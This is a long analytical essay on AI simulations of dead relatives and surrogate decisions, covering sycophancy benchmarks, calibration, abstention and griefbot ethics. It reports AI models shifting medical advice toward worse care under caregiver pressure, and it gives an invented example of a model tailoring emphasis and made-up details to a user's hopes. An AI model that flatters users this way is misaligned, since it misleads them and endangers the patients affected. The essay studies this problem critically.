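Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this in cases where someone asks for medical advice on another's behalf. Their benchmark, CareDistance, has 450 cases, with 150 each about older adults, children and animals. A language model wrote the cases using clinical guidelines and other professional sources. Each case includes a description of the patient, a question about their care, the care that the source supported and a worse alternative.

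The researchers kept the medical facts fixed and wrote 13 versions of the caregiver's messages. In one version the caregiver expressed no preference, in another they asked for the recommended care, and in a third they asked for the worse alternative. In the other ten, the caregiver behaved in one of five ways, such as showing distress or claiming to know the patient best, and either did or did not ask for the worse alternative.

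Another model played the caregiver and continued the conversation for up to five turns, each a message and a reply. A judging model looked for the first reply that recommended inappropriate care. The failure rates below include only cases where the advising model's first answer was appropriate when the caregiver expressed no preference.

| Model | Appropriate first reply, no preference | Failed by turn five, no preference | Failed by turn five, caregiver wanted worse care | Failed by turn five, caregiver wanted recommended care |
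|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% | 38.0% |

Models sometimes failed in long conversations even when the caregiver wanted nothing in particular, and this accounts for most of Kimi K2.5's failures. But every model failed more often when the caregiver asked for worse care, and the inappropriate replies became much more likely to recommend or permit what the caregiver had asked for. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, despite raising clinical objections.

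A test with a single question would have missed most of these failures. When the caregiver wanted worse care, Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 7.1% of first replies, but in 42.0% of cases by the end of the second turn. Every model's failure rate rose most in the second turn. The caregiver's manner alone raised failure rates by only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points. But when the caregiver wanted the worse option and stressed practical obstacles, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate reached 65.2%.

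The judging model rated the potential harm as moderate or severe in 78.0–91.4% of the failures that followed a request for worse care. However, such requests may raise the failure rate less than the table suggests. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations about older adults and children. In a matched subset, their ratings showed increases of 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 points in the judging model's ratings.

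Mishra and colleagues also tested whether models resist a bad request more firmly when someone else will suffer the consequences. In 112 of the cases about older adults, they compared a patient asking for the worse option with an adult child asking for it on the patient's behalf. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

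When an adult child pressed for worse care, the models' replies seldom included a question about the patient's preferences or a recommendation to check them. One or the other appeared in 12.6% of the first inappropriate replies and, in conversations where the advice stayed appropriate, in 17.5% of the final replies. These figures seem to cover only one reply from each conversation, so they may miss earlier questions.

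An extra instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children where the caregiver combined one of the five manners with a request for worse care, the instruction lowered Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%. Qwen 3 8B's rate hardly changed.

### How far the comparison applies to Maya

Maya's question about the care home closely resembles a CareDistance case. If she hopes to move abroad, it would be convenient for her to have her father somewhere safe, and she is the one describing his falls to the AI. An AI that goes along with her might recommend the care home without asking what he wants. Her father is alive, so she can solve this by asking him.

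When relatives project their own preferences onto a patient, checking the patient's own words may reveal the mistake. Maya's account of Ruth can't be checked this way. An AI can ask Maya whether her mother ever discussed living abroad, but the answer comes from Maya, who has her own preference. A sycophantic simulation of Ruth could repeat that preference in her mother's voice, and Maya might count it as a second opinion.

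The tasks themselves are less comparable. Each case in CareDistance had a better and a worse answer, so the researchers could call a change of advice a mistake, but no guideline establishes what Ruth thought. A model may be even easier to sway without a guideline, though CareDistance didn't test this. The researchers also told the simulated caregivers to keep repeating their request, and Mishra and colleagues say their results don't show how often real caregivers do this. The advising models played doctors and vets, and a model playing Ruth might behave differently.

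Maya is deciding about her own life, so her wish is a good reason to go or stay. But it isn't evidence of what her mother would have said, unless her mother's view depended on what Maya wanted.

Research on personal disputes may come closer to Maya's situation. Mishra and colleagues cite *ELEPHANT*, a 2026 benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues, as evidence that language models validate users' perspectives in conflicts with other people. If Maya suspects that her mother would have disapproved of the job, she is in a sort of conflict with her mother, and the AI receives only Maya's side. *Tool or Companion?* argues that excessive validation can reinforce itself and strengthen harmful beliefs. It also warns that training models to be less sycophantic may only shift the problem if people still look to machines for approval. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it fits Li and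 Lan's interviews, in which users did much of the reshaping themselves.

### The job abroad, asked with two different hopes

Suppose Maya gives the AI the same record twice: the regret Ruth confided to a friend about turning down the post in Canada, how glad she was in her last months to have Maya nearby, and her husband's two falls since her death. Both times Maya asks, "Would Mum have wanted me to take the job?" and adds one sentence that shows what she hopes for. The replies are invented to show how a sycophantic model could use the same facts.

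| | Maya hopes to go | Maya hopes to stay |
|---|---|---|
| What she adds | "I haven't been this excited in years." | "I've felt sick ever since they offered it." |
| What the reply emphasises | Ruth regretted turning down Canada. | Ruth loved having Maya nearby. |
| How it explains the opposing evidence | Ruth was ill when she said she was glad to have Maya close. | Ruth's regret about Canada was a passing remark to a friend. |
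| What the AI invents | She would have hated to be the reason Maya stayed. | She would have lain awake worrying about Maya's father. |
| Conclusion | Go | Stay |

The wish affects which fact the AI treats as central, which one it explains away, and then what it invents. Neither reply gets a recorded fact wrong, so Maya could check every fact in the one she received and find nothing to object to. She would need to see both replies to notice the problem, which is the idea behind a paired test.

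The gap could widen if Maya continued the conversation because the first reply was more cautious than she had hoped. If she wants to go, she might answer that her mother always told her not to arrange her life around other people. If she wants to stay, she might answer that her mother drove across the county every Sunday to see her own parents. Both memories may be accurate, but in each case she searched for one only because she disliked the reply. The AI now has more evidence for the conclusion she prefers, and if it saves a summary, it may describe Ruth as a strong believer in independence in one case and a devoted family woman in the other.

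When Maya is excited, she may be asking what Ruth would have advised, and when she is anxious, what Ruth would have hoped for. Different answers therefore don't always mean that the AI has flattered her. The AI should find out which question she means before it uses her mood as a clue.

The real Ruth might also have changed her advice after hearing how Maya felt. Many parents do, and a simulation that ignored Maya's feelings could be a poor likeness. If Ruth's messages show that she questioned Maya's plans at first but always supported her once Maya really wanted something, an AI could reasonably predict support in both cases. But it would have to base that prediction on the messages, since a sycophantic model would predict the same support from a mother who never backed down. Even if the prediction were accurate, Maya would learn little about whether the job was a good idea, because her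 mother would have been responding to what Maya wanted.

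## Keeping confidence in line with the evidence

Even good predictors of a person's choices are often wrong, so Maya needs to know how likely a reply of "go" or "stay" is to be right. An AI can easily attach a percentage to its answer, but it is much harder to make that percentage match the evidence about Ruth.

### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is how closely a predictor's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct.

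The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from what happened:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a predictor is right 68% of the time, like the average relative in the medical studies, but always gives 90% confidence. Each correct prediction scores 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, so its average score is 0.68 × 0.01 + 0.32 × 0.81 ≈ 0.266. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%. If it made the same predictions with 68% confidence, its score would improve to about 0.218.

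Another measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bands by stated confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

| Confidence the predictor gives | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.266 | 0.22 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.18 |
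| Always 68% | 0.218 | 0 |
| 86% on half the questions, 50% on the rest | 0.185 | 0 |

All four predictors are right 68% of the time overall. The one in the bottom row is right on 86% of the questions where its confidence is 86%, and on half of the others. It has the best Brier score because its confidence separates strong predictions from guesses. A predictor that always gives 68% is perfectly calibrated, but Maya can't tell from its confidence whether its answer about the job is one of its better ones.

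Abstaining means declining to predict because the evidence does not support a prediction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a scoring rule to determine when to abstain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ). If Maya thinks a wrong answer about the job would be three times as bad as a right one would be good, λ is 3 and the threshold is 75%. A predictor that is right 68% of the time should then abstain, but it will answer if its confidence is 90%.

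### Building an estimate about Ruth

Before the AI looks at anything Ruth wrote, it can only go by what similar people chose. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) calls this a cold start, when a system has only its starting estimate of a user's preferences. As an invented example, suppose 60% of mothers like Ruth would have told their daughters to take the job.

Maya then finds a letter in which Ruth urges a niece to accept a post in Melbourne. Suppose Ruth was twice as likely to write this if she would have told Maya to go as she was if she would have told her to stay. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, is easiest to apply using odds:

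new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if she favoured the option

A 60% probability is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The letter doubles the odds to 3, a probability of 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.

The result depends on what share of similar mothers would have said "go". If the share is 50%, the same letter raises the estimate to 67%, and if it is 70%, the estimate rises to 82%. Nobody knows the true share, so "somewhere between two in three and four in five" is a fairer summary than "75%".

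It is also hard to judge how much more likely the evidence is under one outcome than another. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that prompts a language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how typical the new evidence would look if each outcome were true. Rated this way, the letter to the niece may seem like weaker evidence than it did at first, because plenty of mothers encourage other people's daughters to emigrate and dread their own daughters leaving.

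Maya's retelling should usually change the estimate less than Ruth's own words. Suppose there is no letter, and Maya tells the AI that Ruth gave the niece this advice by phone. Ruth had a 40% chance of giving it if she favoured Maya's move and a 20% chance if she didn't, the same two-to-one ratio. But Maya hopes to go, so suppose there is also a 30% chance that she would report the advice even if Ruth never gave it. The AI would then receive this report 58% of the time if Ruth favoured the move (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) and 44% of the time if she didn't (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). The ratio drops from 2 to about 1.3, and the estimate rises from 60% to only 66%.

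A memory that goes against Maya's hopes deserves more weight, because she is less likely to have imagined it. If she wants to go but mentions that her mother once begged her to stay, the AI should take that seriously.

An AI can also give too much weight to several remarks from the same period. *Agentic-Priors* multiplies the probabilities of a person's choices, which assumes that the choices are independent once the person's preferences are fixed. Suppose Ruth told Maya in three phone calls during her last winter how glad she was to have her nearby, and each remark was twice as likely if Ruth wanted Maya to stay. If the AI treats the remarks as independent, its estimate of the probability that Ruth would have told Maya to go falls from 60% to 16%. But Ruth was ill and lonely that winter, which could explain all three remarks. If the AI counts them as one piece of evidence, the estimate falls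 only to 43%. A similar remark from ten years earlier, when Ruth was healthy and busy, would add more evidence than a fourth phone call that winter.

The forecasting system corrects for overcounting by raising each ratio to a power below 1, which was 0.35 in one experiment. Using 0.35 for Ruth's three remarks gives 42%, almost the same as counting them as one remark. The match is partly luck, because nobody has worked out the right power for remarks a mother makes over the phone.

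Language models don't reliably do this kind of updating. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 50 film ratings from a new user, one at a time, and had to infer the user's type. Larger models gave the correct type more and more probability, though less than Bayes' rule would, and they did not reliably turn this into accurate predictions of other ratings. *BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when researchers only put a person's earlier answers in the prompt, the model's beliefs about the person were often inconsistent with those answers. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated less accurately as an interaction went on, a concern if Maya talks to the chatbot for weeks.

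Models can also rely too heavily on what type of person someone is. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 people from a survey of 28 European countries, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each person. The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in people's real answers. In the models' answers, they produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. A model told that Ruth was a retired nurse who hated fuss may therefore predict what such a woman would say with far too much confidence.

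### Three sources of doubt

An estimate of 75% can be uncertain because the record may be false or may not apply to this choice, or because there may be no answer to find. Maya can respond differently to each of these, so the AI should say which one it means.

The record may be wrong because Maya misremembered something, a letter has the wrong date, or an earlier chatbot invented a remark. If the estimate depends on a doubtful item, the AI should name that item and give the estimate without it. For example, if the estimate is 75% with the Melbourne letter and 60% without it, and there is a one-in-five chance that Ruth's sister wrote the letter, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 60% = 72%. Maya might be able to tell who wrote it by checking the handwriting.

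Even if the letter is genuine, it may not apply to this choice, because the niece was 22 and had no widowed father to look after. The AI should state what the letter covers and what it leaves out, and move its estimate back towards the 60% for similar mothers. Maya would need evidence about a more similar decision, such as how Ruth reacted when a friend's only daughter moved away. Proof that Ruth wrote the letter would not make it more relevant.

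Ruth may also have been torn, in which case there is no answer to find. The AI should then tell Maya that she can stop searching, and describe what pulled her mother each way. From "50%" alone, Maya couldn't tell whether Ruth was torn or had a firm opinion and left no trace of it.

Computer scientists make similar distinctions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) separates questions that leave out necessary information, questions where the accompanying text leaves it out, and questions nobody knows the answer to. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench, a test that covers six reasons a question may be unanswerable, including false premises, subjective questions and answers that have changed since the model's training. But the test sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable, so a model could score well without being able to tell Maya whether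 to look for another letter or stop looking.

### When a number misleads more than words

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people often find words more natural than numbers for expressing uncertainty, though numbers are usually more precise and less ambiguous. The choice matters because the way an AI expresses uncertainty can affect how much people trust it, whether they rely on it and what they decide, according to research reviewed in *U-Lens* (2026).

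A number is useful when it comes from counting. If a patient preference predictor has been right for 70% of a large group of similar patients, a family can check that figure. A "75%" for Ruth comes from an invented starting point and a rough judgment about a letter. It is more misleading than "probably" because it looks like a measurement. It is even worse if Ruth had no settled view, or if Maya hasn't decided whether she is asking what her mother would advise or what her mother would hope for.

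Words for probability can also mislead. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people's interpretations of "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" overlap enough to support standard scales. But it also describes an analysis of 20 studies in which people broadly agreed on such words, with the notable exception of "possible", so an AI advising Maya would do better to avoid that word. Language models interpret these words roughly as people do, but their interpretations depend far more on how probable they already rate the statement. A model might therefore take "likely" to mean a higher probability when the statement describes an ordinary mother than when it describes an unusual one.

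About the job, the AI could tell Maya that her mother would probably have encouraged her, that "probably" means about a two-in-three chance or slightly better, and that this guess rests mainly on one letter to someone else. The number keeps her from reading "probably" as "almost certainly", and knowing the evidence lets her disagree with the guess.

### What models do with too little information

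The models in the following experiments range from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, so the failure rates may now be lower.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models detect when someone's stated preferences don't settle a question. Suppose Ruth ranked what she wanted from life as family nearby, a garden, interesting work and money. Her ranking doesn't show whether she would prefer family and money to a garden and interesting work. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B almost always answered such questions by picking the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption.

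Letting the models write code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into the program. Adding a multiple-choice option for "not enough information" helped most, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option on some questions where the preferences were enough to determine the answer.

Preferences can also become uncertain over time. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which a simulated user stated a preference, then showed signs of doubt, and in some cases revised it. Human judges wanted the assistant to act directly on a settled preference in 90.4% of cases, but on an uncertain one in 8.5%. In the remaining cases, they preferred it to ask, check or hedge. Across eight models, replies used a suitable approach 83.1% of the time when the preference was settled, 36.9% when it was uncertain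 and 47.9% after it had been revised.

Yet when a preference was uncertain and the models only had to choose the best of four replies, they picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They could recognise a cautious reply but usually didn't write one. A chatbot might similarly repeat what Ruth said about independence at fifty and ignore signs that she felt differently at seventy.

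The same thing happens with missing facts. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. The researchers also read the reasoning that two open models wrote before answering. One of them, Qwen3-30B, noted the missing information in 52.9% of cases but abstained in only 21.1%.

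In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions. They then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer."

| Model | Accuracy, correct option present | Average confidence | Abstained, correct option removed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
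| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

GPT-5's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the ordinary questions, but it abstained only half as often as GPT-4o when the correct option was removed. Good calibration on answerable questions therefore doesn't show that a model will abstain when no option is correct. Warnings in the prompt that details might be missing hardly changed any model's confidence on the ordinary questions.

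The test is somewhat unfair, though. The questions still contained enough information to answer them, and only the right option was missing. A model that could work out the right answer might reasonably have rejected "insufficient information" as false and picked the closest remaining option.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models act on their own confidence. They told ten models how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 0.1 to 100, and let them abstain without penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the models answered nearly every question, however large the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. A chatbot may therefore give Maya the same answer even if she tells it that the decision is serious and that it should reply only if it is sure.

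### Whether the model's confidence is still useful

A model's stated confidence can be too high and still show which predictions are better than others. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested language models on 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, including social surveys and medical records. The models received facts about an individual case and estimated the probability of another. The median expected calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On some tasks, nearly all of a model's probabilities were too high, and on others nearly all were too low.

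Even so, probabilities close to 0% or 100% tended to be more accurate than those near the middle. Ren and colleagues measured this with a score that is 1 when every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 when confidence doesn't help tell them apart. Scores ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 and were higher on tasks the model was already good at, so confidence is less useful for spotting errors on tasks where the model makes more of them.

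Success on one question was also a poor predictor of success on another. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in performance came from differences between datasets, and the rest from differences between questions about the same dataset. If a chatbot correctly guesses Ruth's favourite hymn and her views on private schools, Maya shouldn't take this as evidence that it is right about the job.

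Relatives' confidence is also a weak guide to their accuracy. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that surrogates' confidence correlated only weakly (0.18) with one measure of their accuracy and not significantly with three others.

If Maya asks the AI the same question ten times, she learns how consistent the model is. Nine answers of "go" don't mean there is a 90% chance her mother would have agreed. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation in people's answers that their descriptions couldn't explain. The models gave much the same answer each time, but those answers correlated at less than 0.3 with the real person's.

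Software outside a model can make better use of the model's stated confidence than the model does. Wang and colleagues discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below λ ÷ (1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 and improved every other model's score too. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The rule can't work properly when a model's stated confidence is too high.

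Instructions can help if they reward a model for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models for their confidence and offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The instructions also included principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. On questions about obscure facts, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. The model withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong and gave 81% of those it would have got right. Discarding its least confident answers worked slightly better for this model, but not for the other two tested.

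Zong and colleagues found that models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for mistakes. This may explain why Wang's threats had so little effect, since Wang's experiment gave no reward for abstaining. Simply telling models to say "I don't know" when unsure was less reliable, and one small model given this instruction answered only 0.2% of the questions.

Training produced larger changes. Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. This raised Qwen3-30B's abstention rate on questions with missing information from 21.1% to 72.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 97.5% to 93.4%. Without this training, prompting the model to check for missing information first gave much of the same benefit, with 65.8% abstention and 94.0% accuracy. Dey and colleagues found no consistent improvement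 from five kinds of prompting, but training four open models to match their approach to the state of the evidence raised the share of suitable replies from 48.0% to 65.5%.

These methods worked on questions whose answers researchers could check, or on conversations where they had decided in advance how certain the preference was. Nobody has tested them on the wishes of the dead. A digital twin of a living person can pass questions it is unsure about to that person. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions when its confidence was above 75% and passed on the other 48.9%. The answers it did give were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. A simulation of Ruth can't pass questions to her, so it has to leave a question unanswered when the evidence is too weak.

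## How an AI should answer

Suppose an AI has read Ruth's messages and letters and has a rough idea of how likely she was to favour each option. When Maya asks, "Mum, should I go?", the AI could decline to answer, describe the evidence, or reply in Ruth's voice.

### Four policies

The strictest policy is for the AI to decline, telling Maya that it can't know what her mother would have wanted and perhaps offering to talk about the job itself. Spitale and Germani come close to this position in *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025). They think a griefbot should preserve what someone left behind without adding to it, and they worry about people who make life decisions "because my AI mom said so."

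The best argument for declining is that Maya can't mistake a refusal for her mother's opinion. Declining also doesn't rely on the model to detect when it has too little evidence, which models often fail to do. But it can withhold help that carries almost no risk. If one of Ruth's letters names a beach, an AI that won't discuss her wishes keeps the answer from her daughter. Maya may also ask a less careful chatbot.

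Under the second policy, the AI describes the evidence in the third person: "She regretted turning down Canada, but she never wrote about a choice like yours." Marchegiani's search tool would do this without predicting anything. Earp and colleagues would add a prediction, with citations to the evidence for it.

Writing about Ruth in the third person lets the AI separate its own doubt from hers. If it writes "I'm not sure, love" as Ruth, Maya will probably conclude that her mother was torn, when the record may contain nothing on the subject. In the third person, it can write "she seems to have been torn" or "I have nothing from her about this".

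The third policy is to play Ruth when Maya wants to chat about the garden or old holidays, but to leave the role when she brings up a decision. Some participants in the study by Manning and colleagues imagined switching between versions this way, using the first person when they wanted closeness and the third when they needed control. Maya would keep whatever comfort the conversations give her and lose only the part most likely to mislead her. But it can be hard to tell when a decision has come up. "Do you like my flat, Mum?" is small talk, but "I'm thinking of giving up the flat" may be a request for advice.

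Under the fourth policy, the AI gives the simulated person's verdict whenever the user asks for it. Morris and Brubaker describe benefits that a defender could cite, though they don't argue for the policy as a rule. Someone might simulate themselves to give advice at events they won't live to see, such as a great-grandchild's wedding, and relatives might be comforted to know they could hear it. A defender could add that Maya is an adult, knows she is using software, and could have imagined the same reply without it.

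This argument would be fairly strong if Ruth had built the simulation herself for this purpose, but it is much weaker when Maya made it afterwards from a description. Morris and Brubaker also warn that people may rely too heavily on a simulation's advice, or treat the simulation as an oracle and do whatever it suggests.

For serious decisions, the third-person answer is the best default. Role-play with an exit is a reasonable alternative for someone who has chosen to talk to a simulated parent. A verdict in Ruth's voice does little harm if Maya is choosing between dahlias and roses. The AI should decline to predict what Ruth would say when it has no evidence, though it can still help Maya look for some.

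### What people did with each version

The most direct evidence on this choice comes from Manning and colleagues, who had 16 people aged 22 to 50 talk with both kinds of griefbot. Each participant chose one dead relative or friend and chatted with each kind for about 20 minutes over Zoom, in random order. A researcher pasted the participant's messages into ChatGPT, checked the replies and sent them back, so each reply took 60 to 90 seconds.

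Participants generally preferred the first-person version because it felt closer. One man said it was like "actually talking with my grandpa", and a woman said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. But a woman who had lost her mother found it "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". Another participant said the third-person version gave her room to think, while the first-person one drew her into feeling. Room to think could help someone deciding whether to accept a job offer.

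Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man stopped believing in his simulated stepfather after one greeting his real stepfather would never have used, even though the chatbot got the stepfather's background right. Another participant was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how the chatbot came up with it, though the question would suit almost anyone.

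This is a sensible way to judge a simulation for people who want company, but a poor way to judge advice. Maya might trust a wrong opinion because it used the right endearment, or reject a correct one because it began with "Hi sweetie."

Several participants also ignored the third-person framing and began writing to "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as the chatbot introduced itself as speaking about that person. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. The man who told his grandfather he didn't know if he was "on the right path" was writing to the third-person version. It described what his grandfather would have said, and he replied, "That sounds like him."

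The chatbot worked from the grandson's own description, so his reaction shows that the reply fitted his memories, but not that his grandfather would have given the same advice. Still, saying "you" to a chatbot doesn't prove that someone is confused. One participant explained that she didn't see it as a person but said "you" anyway, much as people do at a graveside.

A model can also make things up when it talks about the dead in the third person. One woman liked a line about how her grandmother "might have spoken about him with a slight shake of the head", but the model had probably invented the gesture. So an AI that talks about Ruth this way still has to tell Maya which parts come from her mother's letters.

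The study did not measure decisions, and Manning and colleagues don't report what the grandson did about his path. Each person had only one session, with researchers present, and all had been willing to try a griefbot. The radio programme Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (2026) called the results "positive". That fairly describes how people felt, but it doesn't mean they received good advice.

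The study also can't show whether a familiar voice makes people more likely to do what it suggests. One participant said, "To hear that in her voice, that's crazy!" although she was reading typed text. Real audio might have a stronger effect, but testing that would require an experiment that gives people the same advice in different voices.

### A dead man's statement in court

In one court case, a simulated dead person apparently affected a decision. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, his family showed an AI-generated video of him as a victim impact statement, which describes the harm done by a crime. Spitale and Germani recount that the simulated Pelkey spoke forgivingly to the man who shot him, and that the judge said he "loved that AI".

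In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the man's manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing (Bontke, 2026, *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*). It found that the video had unfairly affected the original sentence (KYMA, 2026, *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*). The court referred to "undue emotional weight," and Pelkey's sister, who had made the video, responded, "Chris' sentiment does not change" (Gault, 2026, *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*).

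Pelkey's sister may be right about what he would have felt. But he could not have left a statement about his own killing, so someone else had to write the words, and the video presented them as his. If his sister had told the judge herself that Chris would have forgiven the man who killed him, everyone would have known the opinion was hers and could have asked her why she held it.

Another objection to the video, from Spitale and Germani, is that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and no data about his life could include that experience. They conclude that simulations shouldn't be used as victim statements, where accuracy matters so much.

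If every later event counted against a simulation in this way, that would rule out almost any question about the present, even easy ones. It makes more sense for the doubt to depend on how much the later events matter to the question. Ruth's death probably didn't change which beach she liked, but her husband's falls could have changed her mind about Maya going abroad.

The ruling suggests that a label may not be enough, because the judge knew he was watching an AI and the appeals court still thought the video had affected his sentence. The ruling isn't a model for private decisions, though, since a judge has to be fair to a defendant, while Maya may give her mother's imagined opinion as much weight as she likes.

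### Did the dead person agree to this?

Spitale and Germani would allow a griefbot only if the person it simulates had knowingly agreed to it while alive, much as they might write an advance directive. They also think that its users should agree and that the software should draw only on material the person provided for the purpose. They report that two other ethicists, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, would accept permission from the next of kin as a minimum. The law offers little protection, since the European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead.

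Ruth never agreed to any of this. Spitale and Germani point out that someone might be happy for relatives to read their diary but not for an AI to write new statements in their name. Ruth might likewise have let an AI search her letters but not predict her opinions, or let it predict them but not speak as her. Even if she had wanted a chatbot to tell her grandchildren stories, she might not have wanted it to advise them on whom to marry.

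The strict standard seems too demanding for some uses. It would rule out every simulation made after a death without prior consent, including those that brought relief to many of Li and Lan's interviewees. It would also stop Maya from showing an AI the texts her mother sent her, though she could show them to a friend without anyone's permission. Messages between Ruth and her sister are different, because the sister is alive and may have written about her own troubles.

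When nobody knows what the dead person would have thought of being simulated, the AI should invent as little as possible, which is another reason to quote Ruth instead of speaking as her. If Maya remembers her mother saying she would hate to be turned into a chatbot, the AI should not play Ruth at all.

Other relatives may object too. Spitale and Germani describe fans who made an AI avatar of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang without his parents' consent, and the parents said it "exposed scars". Maya's father might feel the same if she showed him a message from a simulation of his wife.

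### What current rules cover

OpenAI limited griefbots before it published detailed rules for its models. Spitale and Germani recount that in 2021, after news coverage of a man who had used Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, OpenAI temporarily cut off the service's access to GPT-3. They add that the company now requires a label on AI that simulates private individuals. Maya can learn from a label that she is talking to software, but not whether its opinion about the job came from a letter.

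OpenAI's main guidance is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that a model may help users consider what they would want after more thought, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wrote this about living users. But if a prediction about Maya doesn't count as her decision, a prediction about Ruth can hardly count as Ruth's, especially since Ruth can't correct it.

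According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Maya could therefore ask for Ruth's point of view, but the rule doesn't allow the model to choose a version of Ruth who agrees with Maya.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle hard cases. A grieving daughter who knowingly asks for her simulated mother's verdict would be a useful hard case to add, because respecting her request and protecting her own judgement lead to different replies.

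Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude could therefore play Ruth, but the constitution doesn't specify how it should handle a request for her verdict.

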